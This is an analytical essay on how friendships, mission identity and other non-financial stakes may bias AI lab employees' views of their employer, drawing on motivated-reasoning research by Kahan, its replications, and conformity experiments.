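# Social and identity stakes in AI lab employees' views of their employer

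## What it means to have a non-financial stake in a belief

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees see much that outsiders do not, so journalists, legislators and prospective applicants take their opinions of their employer seriously. Employees also have a large stake in those opinions. Part of it is financial, because labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares later at a set price. The non-financial part consists of friendships, self-respect, reputation and past decisions. People disagree about which part biases employees' judgement more.

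An example of that dispute came in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a post about leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. His readers came largely from the safety community, the researchers, funders and forum writers inside and outside the labs who work on preventing severe harm from AI. One of them asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that someone whose work bears on whether a model is safe to train further or release should make sure that a verdict of "unsafe" would not cost them a fortune.

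Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who holds equity, thought his shares hardly affected his decisions. He did not notice them influencing him when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and he supposed that if equity really drove his decisions, he would put more effort into his taxes. He had pledged half of the equity to charity. He would also want Anthropic to prosper even if he owned no shares, because his colleagues held vastly more equity than he did, much of it destined for causes he cared about. He freely admitted that he was biased by his social environment, his stable high-status job, his reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know, and he said his equity contributed a "tiny tiny fraction" of his total bias.

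Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so Thomas never having thought about the money was poor evidence that it had no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders had reason to worry about this but kept his estimate. Someone else accepted that a circle of friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing may well compromise a person's judgement more than equity does, but drew the opposite practical conclusion, that people should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the social bias. This commenter added that the same applied to AI pessimists, though it seemed reasonable to hold people at a lab to a stricter standard.

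The commenter's point about awareness also applies to friendship. If introspection cannot detect the pull of shares, it cannot measure the pull of friends either, so Thomas's ranking of the two is an informed guess. Even if he is right, the smaller pressure may still be large enough to matter, so the case for more precautions still holds. Thomas also makes a concession when he mentions his colleagues' equity, because a person who wants the lab to prosper so that its staff can fund good causes has a reason to think well of it regardless of his own pay.

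### Stakes and beliefs

A stake in a belief is something a person gains or loses by holding it, whether or not the belief is true. Equity, for example, gives an AI lab employee only an indirect stake in believing that her employer makes the arrival of advanced AI safer. An engineer who privately decides that her lab does harm still owns the same shares, and their price hasn't changed. She loses money if she acts on that conclusion, say by resigning before her equity vests (becomes hers to keep) or by talking the company out of a profitable release.

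A non-financial stake is any stake other than money, and it can depend much more directly on the belief than a financial one does. If an engineer thinks of herself as someone who is helping, she loses that self-image as soon as she stops believing it, even if nobody else ever finds out.

Lab employees have four non-financial stakes in what they believe about their employer. The first is loyalty to colleagues, because an employee who concludes that the lab does harm must also conclude that her friends are taking part in it. The second is mission identity, which means seeing oneself as someone whose work serves the lab's declared purpose. A person can have this without much affection for the company itself. The third is standing in the safety community, which can push an employee's views in either direction because some people there respect a job at a lab and others hold it against whoever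 takes it. The fourth is the difficulty of admitting that a past choice was wrong, which grows with every offer the employee turned down and every friend she persuaded to join. People who resign from labs in protest and critics who never worked at one have similar stakes, since they also have allies, a self-image and a record of public statements.

Stakes have a lot of room to influence beliefs about whether a lab does good, because those beliefs are hard to test. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. As part of his case, he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the version without it. He warned that this exercise could mislead and said he was less sure of the answer than he would like to be. Nobody can observe both versions to check. An engineer with a stake in her bridge design eventually learns whether the bridge stands,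 but a lab employee can hold either view of her employer for years without seeing a result that plainly refutes it.

### Three routes from the workplace to the statement

A workplace can shape what its staff say by changing what they want to be true, what evidence they see, or what they dare to say. These influences look alike from outside. Suppose Ruth tests models at a lab that has just released one. When a friend asks her how it went, she says, "The team took the testing seriously."

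Perhaps Ruth has read every test result, including a bad one. She went through the bad result line by line until she found a weakness in the method, but she didn't check the good results this way. This didn't feel dishonest to her, since checking surprising results is a tester's job. But her closest friends had worked on the release, and because she wanted it to have been sound, she scrutinised only the result that suggested otherwise. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without realising it, so as to reach a conclusion one has reason to want. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the reason is to keep one's place in a valued group. One participant in the exchange under Carlsmith's post expected this to happen at labs. The participant argued that measurements of AI risk are so poor that it will rarely be obvious in any given case that a great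 deal is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear.

Or perhaps Ruth is entirely even-handed and never saw the bad result, because her manager's summary left it out. Thomas has described something close to this. He thinks it is worth watching for leaders who, under social pressure, report things selectively and to their own advantage in ways that "don't feel internally like deception", though he finds it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders coordinate to deceive their staff. Ruth's mistake would then come from her manager's stake rather than her own, and a contractor with no shares and no friends at the company would form the same opinion from the same summary. Outside critics also work from a selection of the facts. They never see a great many things that employees do, and what they do see leans towards leaks, resignations and incidents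 that reached the press.

Or perhaps Ruth saw the bad result, weighed it properly, and thinks the release was reckless. She tells her friend that the team took the testing seriously, which is true, but leaves out the rest because it would get back to people she has lunch with. This is self-censorship, which means holding a critical view but not voicing it. It can happen without a gag order. Carlsmith had Anthropic's agreement that he could write freely about most subjects, and he still expected some distortion from informal and social pressure.

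Ruth would also say the same sentence if her lab had run a careful release and she had seen all the evidence and judged it fairly.

Ruth's friend cannot tell these versions of Ruth apart by listening to them. The Ruth who is keeping quiet would answer differently in an anonymous survey, provided she trusted the anonymity. The Ruth who never saw the result would change her mind if someone showed it to her. The Ruth who explained the result away has already seen it, and she would answer an anonymous survey the same way she answered her friend, so she is the hardest to detect. She may also be the most convincing, because she is sincere and knows the details.

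In a real lab the routes overlap. The forum essay *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, which is about where Anthropic's newly rich staff will donate, predicts that they will converge enough to shape the field they fund. The causes it lists include a shared information environment, social network and financial interest in the company. The essay presents this prediction as testable and allows that many individual employees will dissent. Its list usefully separates information from interest, but the social network belongs to more than one route. Ruth would hate to think badly of her friends at work, gets most of her news about the lab from them, and has them in mind as her audience when she decides what to leave out.

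### Why money is easier to isolate

Thomas may be right that money is the smaller pressure. It is easier to point to, because it has an amount, an owner and a date. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 made much of this public. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, in The Business Times, drew on a company filing and reported that holders of the company's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. Totals for all staff equity range from $232 billion, in Compton's (2026) *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, to more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price, in Cameron's (2026) *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The company had about 5,300 employees.

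How much each of them owns is less clear from outside, since the filing does not break the total down by person. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that around 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, a figure that Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* repeats. The research firm Sacra estimated roughly 2,800 people, counting former staff as well but only vested equity. Anyone with access to the company's share register could settle the disagreement, but there is no similar record of how much an employee would mind losing her friends.

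When employees can sell their equity matters as much as how much they hold. The Business Times reported that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35 per cent after the company's results for 2026. An outsider who wonders whether money is shaping what employees say can therefore compare what they said before and after they were free to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those facts describe his financial stakes in both companies fairly well, although the size of the OpenAI holding is missing. His non-financial stakes have no vesting date. His resignation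 post had more than 115 million views when Axios spoke to him, and anyone in that position who later changed their mind would have to do it in front of a very large audience.

An employer can also remove a financial stake. The forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that almost everyone whose job at a lab is to sound the alarm stands to lose huge sums by doing so, and proposes paying them in cash instead. Carlsmith pointed out that a salary can bias people too, if they fear losing it by making trouble. Still, the proposal would remove the evaluators' equity stake, and it is hard to think of a payroll change that would remove their loyalty. Pledging equity to charity does less than it seems to, because it changes who will receive the money but the amount still depends on the share price.

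The Institute of Medicine, an American medical advisory body, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement. Steinbrook, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, notes that its list of secondary interests included professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends and colleagues. The Institute still concentrated on money, because financial interests are "relatively more objective, fungible and quantifiable" and rules can deal with them more effectively and fairly. It did not think they were necessarily more corrupting than other interests. The focus on money in conflict-of-interest rules is therefore not evidence that money biases people most.

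The effect of money is hard to measure even when there is a clear record of it. At Anthropic, wealth is more closely tied to hiring date than to rank. Staff who held options at the end of 2023 could buy shares for an average of 52 cents each, according to The Business Times, compared with $1.30 for options granted in 2024, and the shares listed at $83. The people who joined earliest tend to have gained the most per share, and they have also had the longest to make friends at the company, defend it in public and make its purpose part of how they see themselves. If they think better of Anthropic than recent hires do, it will be impossible to tell from that comparison whether money is the reason.

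It can be unclear even which way a financial stake pushes someone. When an employee with shares warns that AI might cause human extinction, some listeners think he is speaking against his own interest, while others think he is advertising a very powerful product. A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought the second reaction was very common. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation post, so he evidently expected that reaction.

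### Why a stake does not make a belief false

A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a stake in believing that her patient needs one, but the patient may still need it. The Institute of Medicine's definition refers to circumstances that create a risk, and those circumstances can exist even when the judgement is sound. We learn something about Ruth when we learn that she has friends on the release team, but whether the release was careful depends on the tests and what the lab did with them. Naming her stake is also not enough to determine how much less weight, if any, her friend should give to what she says.

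Having a stake in a belief does not make the belief false, whether the person is criticizing a company or defending it. Coxon's equity in a rival company does not refute his worries about the pressure to cut corners at Anthropic, and Thomas's equity in Anthropic does not refute his view that its leaders mean well. A stake also often comes with relevant knowledge. Ruth's friendships give her a reason to think well of the release, but they are also how she knows who stayed late to rerun the tests.

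## Identity-protective cognition and how well it is established

In one version of Ruth's story, she scrutinized the bad test result and accepted the good ones because her friends had worked on the release. Nobody could establish that just by watching her, because the bad result might have been odd, or she might have had sound reasons to expect the release to go well. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has run experiments, mostly with American voters, to try to distinguish between explanations like these. He argues that people tend to credit evidence that agrees with the position of a group they value and dismiss evidence that doesn't, because disagreeing with the group would damage their standing with people they depend on.

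The identity-protective cognition thesis covers only a few factual questions. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections. They split when an opinion comes to signal group membership, so that people who hear "gun control cuts crime" infer whose side the speaker is on. A voter who is wrong about climate change does not suffer for the mistake, because her opinion has too little influence to alter either the climate or the law. If she disagrees with her friends about it, she can lose their trust and sometimes work as well. It is therefore in her interest to weigh the evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement with them, although a country where everyone does this will be slow to agree on real dangers.

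### How a group can set the weight of evidence

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, builds the thesis on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks it 75 per cent likely that a lab does good holds odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. When she learns something new, she multiplies:

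new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a certain kind of leaked memo turns up three times as often at labs that do harm as at labs that do good. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the lab does good is then 1/3, so a reader who started with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of that claim divides them by three and ends at even odds.

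Bayes' theorem does not specify how to estimate the likelihood ratio. A reader who wants the truth estimates it from things like who wrote the memo and how the writer could know. A reader with confirmation bias estimates it from what she already believes, and gives the memo less weight because it disagrees with her. In identity-protective cognition, she gives it less weight because accepting it would put her at odds with her group, and she usually doesn't notice that this is the reason.

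Kahan and two colleagues looked for identity-protective cognition by showing members of the public the credentials of eminent scientists, one of them a meteorologist with a Harvard doctorate, a chair at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Half the participants read that the scientist thought a risk was high, and the other half read that he thought it was low. Whether people considered him an expert depended heavily on whether he agreed with the prevailing view in their cultural group. A lab employee who says that a critic doesn't really understand the technology may be judging expertise in the same way, but she may also be right.

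Confirmation bias could produce that result too, since people usually already believe what their group believes. To separate the two explanations, Kahan and his colleagues presented the same evidence but changed what it meant for the group. Some participants read about geoengineering, a technological remedy for global warming that would make limits on carbon emissions unnecessary. People who favoured free markets then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger. People who distrusted markets found it less convincing than similar people who had read about the need for tighter limits. The existence of a remedy is not evidence of whether the planet is warming, so prior beliefs about the climate don't easily explain the change in ratings.

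### Three readers of the same reports

Hannah, Omar and Lucy work at the same lab and read the same three reports about it, all from independent sources. A careful judge would count each report as 3 to 1 evidence against the claim that the lab does good.

Hannah and Omar both start at even odds. Hannah gives each report its full weight. Omar always finds some reason to treat the report as neutral, but he really does so because his friends at work despise the people who write such things. Lucy starts at 9 to 1 in the lab's favour because she spent months looking into it before she joined. She sincerely thinks the reports are weak, and would think so even if she had no friends there, so she counts each one as 1.5 to 1 against the lab.

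| Reader | Starting odds that the lab does good | Weight given to each report | Odds after three reports | Probability that the lab does good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 against | 1 to 27 | about 4% |
| Omar | 1 to 1 | neutral | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Lucy | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 against | about 2.7 to 1 | about 73% |

Lucy ends up with the best opinion of the lab and has no motive for it, while Omar, who is biased, ends up in the middle. An outsider who looked only at their conclusions would suspect the wrong person. Comparing how far each of them moved helps, since Lucy came down from 90 per cent and Omar didn't move. But people can have an honest reason for not changing their minds. An employee who lived through an incident took account of it when it happened, so she has nothing to revise when a newspaper reports it a year later. And if all three reports had come from the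 same former colleague, the second and third would have deserved much less weight than the first.

Lucy's starting point explains only part of her confidence. If she had given each report its full weight, her odds of 9 to 1 would have fallen to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The difference between 25 and 73 per cent comes from her opinion that the reports are weak. A sceptical friend should ask her about that opinion, for example whether she would have found the same reports just as weak if they had been about a rival lab.

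Kahan makes a similar point with three imaginary Democrats and three imaginary Republicans who read a study on climate change and agree that it counts 3 to 1 in favour of human responsibility. Before reading it, two Democrats and one Republican think humans are probably responsible. Afterwards, all three Democrats think so, but still only one Republican does. The gap between the parties has doubled although nobody was biased, because one Republican was almost certain beforehand that humans were not responsible and the other two Republicans had already read the study. Similarly, if lab staff and their critics disagree more after reading the same exposé, that alone doesn't show that either side reasoned badly.

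Kahan's solution is to give everyone the same evidence, randomly vary what accepting it would mean for their group, and compare how much weight they give it. In one experiment, everyone watched the same film of a protest, but some believed the protesters opposed abortion and others believed they were gay-rights advocates. Viewers were more likely to think the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by if the cause didn't appeal to people with their values.

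### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known experiment in this line of research tested whether people who are good with numbers resist the bias. In spring 2013, Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic recruited 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, measured their numeracy (skill and care in reasoning with numbers), and gave each a small table to interpret. In one version, the table showed results from a made-up skin cream trial.

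| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream made recovery less likely. Most people notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works, but more people used the cream than went without it, so the proportions matter rather than the raw counts. Another version swapped the column headings, so that the cream helped and the tempting answer was that it did harm. The other two versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of the rash.

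Overall, 59 per cent of participants answered incorrectly. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped a great deal and politics made no difference. The most numerate tenth of participants did well on it, with 75 per cent finding the right answer, but only 57 per cent of that group got the gun ban problem right. Numerate liberals did much better than other liberals when the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, but hardly any better when the correct answer was that crime had increased. The pattern was reversed for conservatives.

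The researchers then estimated how much more likely people were to find the correct answer if it fitted their politics than if it didn't. The gap was 45 percentage points among people with high numeracy scores and 25 points among people with low scores. The difference between these gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points.

Kahan and colleagues think this happens because people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. At first glance, the table suggests the wrong answer. Even numerate people accept it if it is welcome, but if it isn't, they look harder and find the mistake, which less numerate people often can't do. If this is right, intelligence would make people better at defending what their group believes, which would be worrying for labs because they hire people for their skill with data.

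### What happened when others repeated it

The experiment supports two claims that have held up differently since. The first is that people read data more accurately when the correct answer suits their politics (the partisan gap). The second is that this gap is larger among more numerate people.

Early replications seemed to succeed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, listed four successful ones, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and one on climate change with 504 Australians. In their own experiment, 746 participants, mostly British, saw either a table about immigration policy or the skin-cream table. The researchers found a bias in line with people's values, but no sign that it was stronger among more numerate people. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could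 have missed a modest effect.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) later attempted a larger replication, with about 3,000 participants, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, say it failed to find any general link between numeracy and political bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, call its results mixed.

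Kahan and Peters had argued that small or unrepresentative samples might explain failed replications. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel that represents the American population, checked with one of the original authors that it was good enough, and recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

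The partisan gap appeared again, with people 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. But more numerate people did better whichever side the answer favoured, and the gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger among the less numerate half (about 19 points) than among the more numerate half (2 points). This is the reverse of the original finding, though the difference could have been due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by independent teams and found one success, six failures and three mixed results. They left out two American studies that Connor and colleagues regard as successes, so the record is somewhat less one-sided than it looks.

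The partisan gap doesn't always appear either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, which American politicians were fighting over at the time. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically.

Kahan has other evidence that careful thinkers are more biased. In his 2013 paper *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, participants took a short test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer. They then read that either believers or sceptics about climate change tended to score higher on it, and judged whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. People rated the test more highly when their own side did well, and the participants who scored highest showed this bias most strongly. This study used a different measure, so the failed replications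 of the gun-control experiment don't refute it, but they do remove what many people considered the strongest support for the general claim.

The claim that AI researchers are especially good at fooling themselves because they are clever relies on a finding that did not hold up in its largest representative test. The opposite claim, that being clever protects them, is no better supported. In Stagnaro's data, numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but politics lowered their accuracy by as many percentage points as it lowered everyone else's.

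### How much prior beliefs explain

A more basic objection to these experiments, which Stagnaro and colleagues credit to an earlier paper by Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, is that what looks like party loyalty could be reliance on prior beliefs. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to look again at a table that seems to show the reverse. A chemist rechecks a reading that contradicts the textbook for the same reason, without any social motive. Experimenters can randomly assign which table participants see but not which party they belong to, and Democrats and Republicans arrive with different beliefs about guns.

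The original data contain a hint of this. People of average politics and numeracy did about 26 percentage points better when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this difference and suggested that many participants, whatever their politics, expected such a ban not to work.

Yu and Opfer tested the objection by asking 1,000 people in advance how they expected a gun ban to affect crime or a new skin cream to affect a rash. Numeracy did not increase the bias when they sorted people by politics, but it did when they sorted them by prior opinion, even for the skin cream, which people are unlikely to lose friends over. These results call for caution because Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose workers Kahan considers unsuitable for such studies.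 Politics was also only weakly related to opinions about gun control in their sample, so it was a poor stand-in for group loyalty.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. Accounting for these reduced the partisan gap only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Participants had a separate advantage of about 6 points when the correct answer agreed with their prior beliefs. This is the best evidence here that group identity has an effect separate from prior beliefs. But a short questionnaire measures beliefs roughly, and the influence of beliefs it misses can still appear as an effect of party, so the true effect of identity may be smaller than 8 points.

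At a lab, prior beliefs would matter a lot. People rarely apply to a company they consider dangerous, so its staff will on average start out nearer to Lucy than to Hannah. Even if nobody at the lab cared what colleagues thought, they would rate a hostile report lower than the company's critics would. The critics start out doubting the company, so they would be slower than the staff to believe a report that cleared it.

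The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre raise a different difficulty in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024). They accept Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning for the sake of argument, but argue that his explanation of the numeracy result doesn't fit it. They say the explanation involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". On his account, if the quick answer is unwelcome to a numerate partisan, she does the arithmetic and gets it right, which is good reasoning. If it is welcome, she stops early and makes the same mistake that most people make. Her politics determine how hard she works, but she never assesses the evidence in the table and then gives it less weight for her group's sake.

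The objection removes some of the support for Kahan's wider thesis but doesn't refute it. It also fits Ruth's case closely. Her criticisms of the bad result may all have been correct, and the damage came from her failure to examine the good results. Her friend is misled either way. She could justify her criticism of the bad result if he asked, so he would learn more by asking how thoroughly she had checked the good ones.

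### Whether expertise protects judgement

Lab employees could reply that experiments on the general public are weak evidence of how professionals like them reason in their own field. Kahan takes this objection seriously, and in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016) he and five colleagues gave problems about ambiguous laws to judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public, varying the facts in ways that should provoke political bias. According to Kahan's summary in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), the public and the students interpreted the laws in line with their own values, while the judges and lawyers agreed with one another whatever their values were. But when asked about the dangers of climate change or legal marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else.

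Kahan's explanation is that training and practice give professionals a large stock of typical cases. A judge reading a new problem recognises what kind it is and which facts matter, and this keeps her attention on those facts. Such recognition works only for problems like the ones she has practised on. The students' results suggest that a partial legal education is not enough to develop it.

Testing an AI model may well be a field in this sense. Ruth has run many tests, seen some fail, and learned which oddities in the data are usually errors. If professional judgement protects anyone at a lab, it should protect her when she is deciding whether a test was sound. No one at a lab has had comparable practice in judging whether the lab makes the world better, which depends on how rival companies would behave without it, how governments respond to it, and what its models will do in years to come.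 Economists, policy staff and historians of technology each know something relevant, but neither they nor the labs' critics have assessed many frontier labs and then learned which ones did good.

That puts the question outside every employee's field, even for the people who think hardest about it. An employee can still have much better information than an outsider, but her profession doesn't entitle her to claim the kind of protection that the judges seem to have had.

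Experts can also misjudge evidence in their own field when their careers depend on the answer. Kahan describes a 1993 experiment by Jonathan Koehler on scientists who had spent years either defending or debunking parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. Koehler sent them a fictional study and varied only whether it found evidence for such powers. Both groups thought the methods were better when the result supported their view. Kahan acknowledges that this could be ordinary confirmation bias, but these scientists had also built their reputations on one side of the dispute. A safety researcher whose reputation rests on the value of working inside labs is in a similar position, as is a critic known for saying that such work only makes the labs look responsible.

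### From political groups to employers

In most of these experiments, the researchers sorted people by their politics, and in none did they ask participants to judge an employer. Kahan treats party, religion and region as rough signs of an outlook that people share with their group, and he does not think politics is special. A company whose staff believe in a common purpose could plausibly be such a group. But employees choose a company as adults and can leave it, and most of them have old friends, a profession and a political side that don't depend on it. A Republican who changes her mind about guns may find it harder to replace her family and neighbours than an employee would to replace colleagues.

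Kahan's own rules about evidence also weigh against applying these findings directly to AI lab employees. He accepts an experiment only if its participants are typical of the people the conclusion is about, and he rejects a study of 41 New York University undergraduates as a guide to how climate sceptics think. He similarly notes that surveys of the public include too few scientists to show whether being a scientist matters. Those surveys include even fewer AI researchers. The 9-point gap in Stagnaro's experiment is an estimate for American adults reading tables about policy, so it is not a reliable estimate of the bias at an AI lab.

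The opinion must also signal membership in the group, and some opinions about a lab probably don't. Thomas publicly listed the ways his job at Anthropic biases him, and Carlsmith published his uncertainty about whether the company is good for the world as he was about to join it. Both evidently expected their colleagues to tolerate this. Carlsmith did come down in the company's favour, though, and a better test would be an employee who came down against it and stayed on good terms with colleagues. If Kahan is right, the bias at a lab should be weak on questions such as whether a particular test had enough data, and strongest on whether the company ought to exist, where expertise would also offer the least protection.

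The condition least likely to hold at a lab is that mistakes have little consequence. A voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect, but an engineer's opinion of her employer affects where she spends her career. If she wants to make AI safer and doesn't realize that her lab is making it more dangerous, she is working against her own goal. If she also advises on releases, her mistake may harm other people. Kahan allows for this, noting that people are also parents, professionals and investors, and that in those roles a habit of agreeing with the group could harm something they care about.

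The incentive to be accurate depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake and when. A parent who is wrong about a child's allergy may find out within the hour, while an engineer who is wrong about her AI lab may retire without finding out. If she changes her mind about the lab, the awkward conversations begin the same week. Even a mistake that harms millions of strangers gives her little reason to judge more carefully unless she expects to learn about the harm and to care. Employees also differ in influence. A tester who can hold up a release has much more than a voter does, but for most of the 5,300 people at a company like Anthropic, one private opinion does little to change what the company does.

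Experiments suggest that people show less bias when they have something to gain from being right. Kahan reports that when Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered to pay participants for correct answers to the gun-control problem, numerate people gave fewer politically biased answers. The money may have made them think harder. Or they may have known the right answer all along and preferred to give the one that suited their side, in which case some of the bias in unpaid experiments was insincere. Either way, the researchers could pay for correct answers only because they knew what those were. A lab could reward Ruth for predicting which of its tests will fail to replicate, but not for being right about whether the company is good for the world, because it can check only the predictions.

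Researchers could quite easily apply Kahan's method to AI labs. They could write an account of a safety incident, tell half the staff of a lab that it happened there and the other half that it happened at a rival, and ask everyone how strong the evidence of negligence was. If people judged the rival more harshly, Lucy's excuse would still be available, because employees may know their own company's procedures and have honest grounds for thinking it careful. To test for motive, the researchers would have to keep the company and the incident the same and vary only the consequences of admitting fault. They could tell half the staff that a finding of negligence would lead to the team losing their jobs, and the other half that it would get the team more help. If the people who expected their colleagues to be sacked rated the evidence as weaker, knowledge of the company's procedures could not explain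 the difference. The same experiment would work on the labs' critics if researchers told half of them that a finding of no negligence would embarrass a campaign group they support.

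## Loyalty to colleagues

Loyalty to colleagues is the wish to think well of particular colleagues and do right by them. Organisational identification is the degree to which a person sees the organisation's successes and failures as her own. *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior* quotes a common definition of identification, a "perception of oneness with or belongingness to the organization".

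If Ruth's whole team leaves for a rival lab, her reaction will depend on which attachment is stronger. If she is mainly loyal to her colleagues, she will want to go with them and will start hoping that the rival is better run than she used to think. If she mainly identifies with her lab, she will stay and feel that her colleagues have let it down.

Employees also believe what their colleagues believe because their colleagues are good at their jobs. Ruth knows little about computer security. If the head of security tells her that the lab's systems are well protected, she ought to become more confident that they are, just as she would trust a structural engineer about a bridge. This deference is reasonable, but from outside it looks just like loyalty. Her friend could ask whether she would believe an equally able person at a rival lab who said the same about the rival's systems. If she would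 want evidence from the stranger but not from her colleague, affection may explain the difference, though she also has a better idea of how reliable her colleague is.

Any of these can change what Ruth believes as well as what she does. Loyalty can lead her to explain away a bad test result because her friends worked on the release. Identification makes criticism of the lab feel like criticism of her, even when it concerns a department where she knows nobody. Deference can change her beliefs even when she has no wish to reach a particular conclusion. If her colleagues are confident and wrong, she will be wrong too, even though she reasoned properly. But all of them can also affect only what she says, without changing her beliefs, and most of the research is about what people say and do.

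### Answering in front of a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines in a group whose other members secretly worked for him and gave wrong answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each participant sat in a row with five of the researchers' assistants, whom they took for ordinary participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, and the real participant answered fifth. On six of the ten lines, the assistants all gave the same wrong answer. Participants got those lines wrong 33 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 10 per cent on one line to 47 per cent on another. When the assistants answered correctly, almost no participants made a mistake.

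Franzen and Mader paid about half the participants, chosen at random, one Swiss franc for each correct answer on top of a 20-franc fee. The error rate fell to 25 per cent, so some people still gave up a little money to avoid contradicting strangers. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sum might have reduced the errors further. Earlier experiments with payment had mixed results. In one they review, by Baron and colleagues, payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. That experiment had only 90 participants, so this may have been chance, but it would make sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has good reason to use other people's.

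The participants also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said so too, compared with 29 per cent when the group said they shouldn't. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of two opposite pressures, and because nobody answered these questions alone, we can't tell how far either one moved people from what they would otherwise have said. Franzen and Mader add that the participants might rarely have thought about such questions, whereas lab employees have usually thought a great deal about their employer. Intelligence made no clear difference to how often people went along with the group when judging the lines, so it does not seem to offer much protection here either.

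These participants answered aloud, and someone who names the wrong line may know which one is right. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, distinguish compliance, agreeing in public while privately keeping one's own view, from acceptance, coming to believe what the group says. They describe earlier experiments in which some participants heard the group's answers but gave their own in private. In one, conformity fell from 43 per cent in public to 12.5 per cent in private, compared with an error rate of 1 per cent among people under no group pressure. In another, it fell from 58 per cent to 33 per cent. Roughly three-tenths of the conformity therefore remained in private in the first experiment, and more than half in the second.

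The private answers are the closest thing in this research to a measure of belief, and they show that a group can change some people's minds even about the length of a line. They don't show that loyalty caused the change. Sowden and colleagues attribute private conformity mainly to people using the group as evidence about the world, which is deference, reasonable or not, rather than loyalty. They expect this to happen most when the facts are ambiguous. Whether a lab makes the world better is far more ambiguous than the length of a line, so employees should be more inclined to take their colleagues' word for it.

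Participants in Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern had never met the people beside them. The study leaves open whether friends would put more pressure on a person's judgement or make it easier to disagree. A 2019 experiment by Ušto and colleagues in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. However, it tested fewer than a hundred students, and sharing a group with someone is a much weaker tie than having eaten lunch with them for four years.

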